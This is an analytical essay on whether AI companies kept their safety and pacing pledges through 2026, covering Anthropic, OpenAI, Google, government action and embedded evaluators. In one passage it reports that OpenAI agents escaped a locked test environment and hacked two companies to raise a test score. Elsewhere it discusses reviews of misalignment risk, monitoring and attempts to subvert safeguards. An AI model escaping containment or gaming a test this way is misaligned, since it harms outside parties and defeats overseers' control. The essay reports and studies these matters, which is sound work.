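For its more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Seven of the nine had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not done so two years after signing.

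The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Its grades therefore partly reflect its own view of what companies should do. Its record of what each company has published is easier to check, and includes promises that were kept. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all filed detailed reports under a voluntary G7 scheme, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have not.

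### What public documents leave out

Auditors who work from published documents depend on the companies they audit for their evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot tell whether a company is doing little or only disclosing little. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but its panel had no way to check this.

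Outsiders may know least about what happens before a model is released. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to use by its own staff, and it said the testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. Outsiders cannot tell whether employees at the other companies were relying on a model before anyone independent had examined it. A slowdown would depend heavily on what companies do before release.

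Information sharing is also hard to check. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared the information on threats and dangerous capabilities that they had agreed to share. It did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported.

Companies also rarely publish evidence that they have broken a promise. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports so that every company would be judged on its own disclosures. An employee's account of a broken promise would therefore not have changed the company's score.

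### OpenAI's computing power and its charter

One of the clearest apparent breaches was by OpenAI, and it became public through people who had worked there. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to "superalignment", its research on controlling superintelligence, over the following four years. In May 2024 the superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

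OpenAI had not explained how it would divide the computing power over the four years, so it could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come. But the promise should have become easier to keep, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total computing power had grown fivefold a year, as the computing power used for the largest training runs has, the promised amount would have been 4 percent of the total after one year and less than 1 percent after two.

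OpenAI pledged in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to artificial general intelligence, but this pledge is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. It would therefore have to judge whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier developer. Some of those developers now expect to reach general intelligence within a few years, but no outsider can show that the pledge's conditions have been met.

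### Google's late report and its pledge on weapons

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Google said this was because the release was experimental. About three weeks later, it published a short report that critics found thin. People were already using the model by then, so the report could not inform the decision to release it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments.

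Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme. In February 2025 it removed both pledges from its published principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

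According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall danger.

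The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own when risks became too high, in some cases by making those pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had established a lasting alternative.

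When several companies adopt such clauses, one careless developer can release all of them from their promises. Suppose three developers each promise to keep strong safeguards unless a rival goes without them. A fourth, which has promised nothing, then releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and one of the three relaxes its own in response. The other two can now point to two rivals and do the same without breaking their promises.

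These clauses may also make a company easier to believe because it is promising less, and others have reason to doubt a promise to hold back even while rivals race. But under the clauses described here, the company itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are good enough. It often has little evidence, because its rivals disclose so little, and it benefits from concluding that the safeguards are inadequate.

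### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what competitors were doing.

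On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this commitment. The new version includes a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and provisions for outside review of those reports. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said the change replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on rivals. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) that Anthropic called the roadmap's contents "public goals" rather than "hard commitments" and said it would openly grade its own progress.

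Anthropic's main reason for easing its policy was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It had also hoped to start a "race to the top" in which other companies adopted similar policies, but the industry had not followed as far as it wanted. It pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation as well. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. A board member objected to the company tying itself "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

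The original commitment was valuable to others because it bound Anthropic in advance. The policy was meant for a moment when stopping would be expensive, and competition is a main reason for that expense. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem, though perhaps not how fast those rivals would advance or how little governments would do.

The policy changed on the same day that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to loosen Anthropic's restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Duffy and Eadicicco write that it was not clear whether the two events were connected. Anthropic lost the contract because it would not give up its limits on AI-controlled weapons and mass domestic surveillance, though in the same period it withdrew a promise that might have made it fall behind the frontier.

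### Whether promises that cost speed fare worse

Companies have fallen short of their safety promises in four ways. They have kept promises late, weakened them with exceptions, rewritten them before acting against them, or breached them while they were still in force. The table groups the main cases by type and includes one promise that every company kept.

| Promise | Outcome | Type | What keeping it would cost |
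|---|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities (White House) | All 16 companies did | Kept | Very little |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 12 of 20 had by December 2025 | Late for some, breached by others | Staff time and some flexibility |
| Report on new models (Google) | Report came about three weeks after release | Late | A short delay |
| Maintain safeguards (OpenAI) | Exception added in case rivals drop theirs | Diluted | Slower releases |
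| Build no AI for weapons (Google) | Pledge removed in 2025 | Rewritten | Military contracts |
| Pause if protections fall behind (Anthropic) | Commitment removed in 2026 | Rewritten | Time, and perhaps the lead |
| Give safety research 20 percent of compute (OpenAI) | Reportedly never delivered | Breached | Compute for other research |

Promises to slow down fared worse than promises to publish safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that all four companies it names as having pledged to pause had weakened or dropped that pledge, while more than half of the Seoul signatories had at least published a framework. METR's comparison also included conditions for halting development at Microsoft, Nvidia, G42 and Magic. The institute did not grade these other four companies, so the share of companies that weakened or dropped such pledges may be lower than its figures suggest.

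Delay may not be the only reason companies break safety promises. Protecting model weights takes money and effort more than it delays a release, yet companies scored lowest on it in the audit of their White House commitments. They also scored poorly on red-teaming, so promises to test models were not much more likely to be kept than other demanding promises. Google's pledge on weapons limited its revenue. A simpler explanation is that companies keep the promises that suit their business and reconsider the others when they become harder to keep.

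Part of the difference also comes from how the auditors measured compliance. When a company publishes what it promised to publish, outsiders can see that it kept its promise. But a company could keep a promise to pause for years without ever having to act, and outsiders wouldn't know how close it had come to having to pause. If the company then removed the promise, they would see the removal but not any influence the promise had on its earlier decisions.

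Companies sometimes accept delays. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from public release in April 2026, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Both companies chose when to delay, which is easier than stopping at a point they had set years earlier.

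### Revising a promise and breaking it

Anthropic's change of policy drew public criticism again in November 2026. On the 18th, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

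The signatories disagree about much else. They include the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the leaders of several groups that want a pause. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Some have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

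Anthropic announced the February revision in a post explaining its reasons, and Kaplan discussed it with a national magazine, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The company has since published three more versions, dated April and May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists a fourth, version 3.4.

The main defence is that a company that revises a policy in public, before acting against it, has not deceived anyone about what it is doing now. The first version of Anthropic's policy said that the company would update it regularly. The Seoul commitments likewise allow a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company explains the changes publicly. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made its commitments and argued internally for the new policy, believes that making such specific commitments was a mistake from the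 start and that aspirational goals work better. On this view, keeping a rule that no longer makes anyone safer would be worse than admitting the error.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments. He still considers them broken promises because other people had relied on them, and he argues that the change made it harder for AI companies to coordinate with each other and with governments in the future. Employees may have joined Anthropic, and policymakers may have trusted it, partly because of a commitment that it later withdrew.

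The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether Anthropic behaved honestly, which depends on what it said about its plans and when. The other is how long the promise will last, which a rival needs to know when deciding whether to slow down. An open revision can end a promise as completely as a breach. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February and it took effect the same day, so a developer that had been holding back because it trusted Anthropic's commitment to pause would have had no time to adjust.

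## What do the companies' 2026 pacing pledges bind them to?

Five months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive signed an open letter about preparing to slow AI down. By December 2026, leaders at all four main American developers had backed pacing in some form. Most of their statements are about what governments or the whole industry should do. Only a few commit a named company to a particular act, and most of those came from Anthropic.

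### The July letter

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted Washington's help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did not promise to slow anything themselves, and most had no power to commit their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Within a week it had 1,324, according to a count quoted by Willison (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

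OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI did not say how fast would be too fast, so no one could show that the point had come and OpenAI had ignored it.

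A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt. OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but it did so after an accident. A rival can infer that OpenAI will stop after a serious failure of its own, but not that it will stop because others have.

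### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, continuing access like that of employees.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
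3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two need partners. For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: bans on plainly dangerous uses, shared tests and limits on self-improvement, and a broad slowdown or temporary halt. He thought a broad slowdown or halt was unlikely in the near future because it would be hard to verify and someone might cheat, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*.

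He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. But until somebody sets a limit on the rate of progress, the evaluators have no limit to verify, and a company could admit them and keep developing as fast as before.

Of the replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, only Altman's contained a specific commitment. He replied that evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, but promised nothing for his own company. Hassabis also backed the call, according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

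### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
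2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories wrote that they were committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so the promise does not depend on what rivals do, unlike the clauses in several companies' safety frameworks. But it has no legal force. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

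None of the four layers limits the speed of AI development, so a developer could comply fully and still double its rate of progress. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Accord may still be useful to a slowdown, because a company with working internal controls and an outside auditor could more easily prove that it was keeping a limit agreed later.

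### The November essay

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) details both. The table pairs each principle with the closest thing Anthropic has done so far.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
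|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before release, and also when training or internal use of a new frontier model begins; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or an approved third party, with power to block release, training or internal use | Lets outsiders review parts of its risk reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to that of employees | Admitted a team from METR in October |
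| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve the next one | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities | Postponed its next large training run |

The postponed run is the clearest case of a developer giving up time. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It wants to use the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and says it will wait longer if that work is not ready in January. At the pace METR measured inside Anthropic, six weeks brings about as much progress as eleven weeks did at the earlier rate. Anthropic will lose less than that because its smaller research projects continue.

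The company has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Its most sensitive models must now run on computing clusters that few people can access. During the 14-day wait, Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose.

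Amodei also makes a promise in the essay that goes much further than these measures. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not depend on any rival, but it does depend on Anthropic reaching an unwelcome conclusion about its own business. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would notice that it was wrong or why it would then stop. Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause at least had a trigger in a published policy.

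### How the pledges compare

The pledges differ most in what they would cost if circumstances changed:

| Pledge | Does it depend on others? | Who could check it? | Cost to its maker | How easily can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter and OpenAI's endorsement | Yes, on government action and a future need | Nobody, since it names no act | Almost none | There is little to withdraw |
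| Evaluators at Anthropic | No | The evaluators themselves | Staff time, possible leaks and bad publicity | At will, but they could say they had lost access |
| Coordination between companies and with other states | Yes | Not yet settled | None until others join | It lapses if others never join |
| Altman's promise of evaluators | No | The evaluators themselves | As at Anthropic | OpenAI's first programme already offers less |
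| Musk's and Hassabis' support | They promised no act | Nobody | Almost none | There is little to withdraw |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors that each company chooses | Staff and audit costs | No legal penalty, some embarrassment |
| Amodei's legislative principles | Yes, on Congress | Anyone who follows Anthropic's lobbying | Large if they become law | Anthropic can change its lobbying, but could not repeal a law |
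| Anthropic's training delay | No | Evaluators with enough access | At least six weeks | Anthropic can resume when it chooses |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Evaluators with enough access | Up to two weeks of AI help per frontier model | Easily, since it is a trial |
| Anthropic's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely | Only on Anthropic's own judgement | Nobody can observe the belief directly | Possibly the whole business | Anthropic need only keep believing that it can |

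By early December, Anthropic had let METR in, reassigned staff and restricted its clusters, and it had not started the training planned for November. OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside groups. Anthropic had yet to make its January decision, OpenAI's assessors had yet to report, and there was not yet a law on pacing or a limit common to several companies. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

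### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR was its first embedded evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR now also works for OpenAI.

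Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then gave up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require METR to remove information in a few categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Other evaluators get less. The terms at the two companies compare as follows:

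| Arrangement | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to that of an employee | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

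OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. Its assessors are the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use.

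The assessors have less access than employees do. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

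If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only after confirming it independently or getting OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and instead linked the programme to the White House Accord, whose looser wording it plausibly satisfies.

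Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that they are too close to the people they would examine, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's role at will. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

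Rivals in a slowdown would most want to know how much computing power goes into training, but Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly. METR might still be able to confirm, without publishing figures, that no large run began before January. A rival would then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is probably easier for OpenAI than for the Chinese government.

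### An outside check on one company's claim

METR's recent reviews give some idea of what such checking can achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

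The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A low rating that relies on limited capabilities needs to be reassessed each time the models improve.

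Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions. METR had far more access for its next review, published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

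This time Anthropic did redact. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the published version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Deeper access led to a more pointed warning, but readers could see less of the evidence behind it. Both reviews examined how dangerous the models were, and neither tested a promise to slow down.

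### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Any company may legally slow down alone, even after seeing a rival do so, but an agreement between companies to slow down could violate US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts treat a pact to limit output much as they treat price-fixing. A pact to delay better models would look like a pact to limit output.

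Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said it should be made to Congress. Companies can more easily agree on common safety tests, because courts usually weigh the benefits of joint standards against any harm to competition.

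Even announcing a conditional pledge can be legally risky. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a rival to collude, partly because of its chairman's remarks about prices on a public call with investors. U-Haul settled. A chief executive who said "we will delay our next model by three months if Google does the same" might be making a comparable offer. Saying the industry should pace itself is safer, but gives rivals much less to rely on. Some of the vagueness in the 2026 statements may therefore come from legal caution.

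Government support could remove the obstacle in several ways. If a law required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need to agree among themselves to do so. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from competition law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, though that would not stop private lawsuits. Competitors may also lawfully join in asking the government for new rules, as the July signatories did.

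A law would also change what each company gains by racing. A company that broke a private agreement would face criticism and perhaps retaliation from its rivals, whereas the law Amodei proposes would let an authority block the company's next model.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay, and sceptics noticed the timing. A warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful can also advertise it, and a promise of care may reassure investors. But new capabilities help companies justify their valuations and infrastructure spending, and slower progress would weaken that case. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it already had the investors' money. It had also released two new frontier models earlier that month. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement,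 according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. They had been volatile since the listing, so the rise is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the six-week delay as a serious sacrifice.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is that established companies want rules smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would be among the first that had to follow them. He also wants federal law to let states go further and to keep existing liability in place.

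Anthropic has been less consistent on state law than the essay suggests. It shared an earlier draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, as the advocate Nathan Calvin pointed out in an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, which he thinks lost it much of a several-month lead. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. Calvin's own list included Anthropic's computing deals and the end of its commitment to pause.

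These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would accept falling behind. According to Calvin's list, the company commented after signing the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that this remark, too, could have gone better. He argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry, and he tells new recruits to inform the employers they turned down which safety practice attracted them. The evaluator pledges are a recent test of this idea. OpenAI almost immediately promised to copy Anthropic's measure, then introduced a narrower version.

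Another objection is that the companies will never have to keep their larger promises. If coordination with China is unlikely, a company gives up nothing by saying it would join. The objection applies to the third step of the September plan but not to the training delay. It applies less to Amodei's request for American legislation, which would bind Anthropic whatever China did.

The companies may also be acting out of fear of their own models. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety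 requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If the report is right, the companies have a selfish reason to slow down, which makes their stated concern more believable but also makes a delay harder to interpret. A developer that cannot safely release its best model loses less by waiting than one that could sell it now, and may speed up again once it has solved the problem. Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would reduce launches without slowing research.

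## What have the American and Chinese governments said and done about restraint?

Anthropic's decision to delay a training run does not bind companies in China. Only the American and Chinese governments could bring both countries' developers under one agreement. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but by early December neither government had publicly offered to slow its own developers.

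### What Washington has said and done

Within two days of Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected a slowdown. On 13 September he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*).

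Trump's tone later softened. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said the technology had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

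The two countries could agree on guardrails without slowing AI development, for example by banning AI from launching missiles or agreeing on a test for models that can help design pathogens. Trump's remarks show that he accepts some safeguards in principle, but they are weak evidence that he would accept a limit on the pace of development.

The US government's most substantial act of the autumn was to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. American rules already kept these companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, often in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS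 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Frontier training runs use far more chips than that. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the main American voice in the AI talks with China, so his department helped draft a restriction on Chinese AI while he prepared to discuss AI cooperation.

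By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI law, according to a comparison in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to pacing AI development because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

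None of the three is law. Until one is, Washington would have to use its existing powers to hold American companies to any deal. The AI Futures Project thinks these powers would be enough, but no president has used them to slow AI, and the White House Accord that companies signed in September doesn't limit how fast they develop it. Beijing would also have more reason to trust a law than a president's remark, because a later president could not repeal the law alone.

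### What Beijing has said and done

Xi has been more consistent than Trump. In Washington in September, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In Shenzhen, he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported.

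Xi's concern is probably sincere, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". But a government can hold this view and still want its developers to advance as fast as they can. Xi has talked about who should control AI but not about how quickly it should improve.

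When Amodei called for a slowdown, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A Global Times editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep its most advanced chips from China, so Beijing was responding to a call for containment as well as a slowdown. As ABC News reports them, neither reply said whether China would join a slowdown on other terms.

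China regulates AI at home more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules show that Beijing can make its companies obey, which a slowdown would require. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public, including those used only for internal research.

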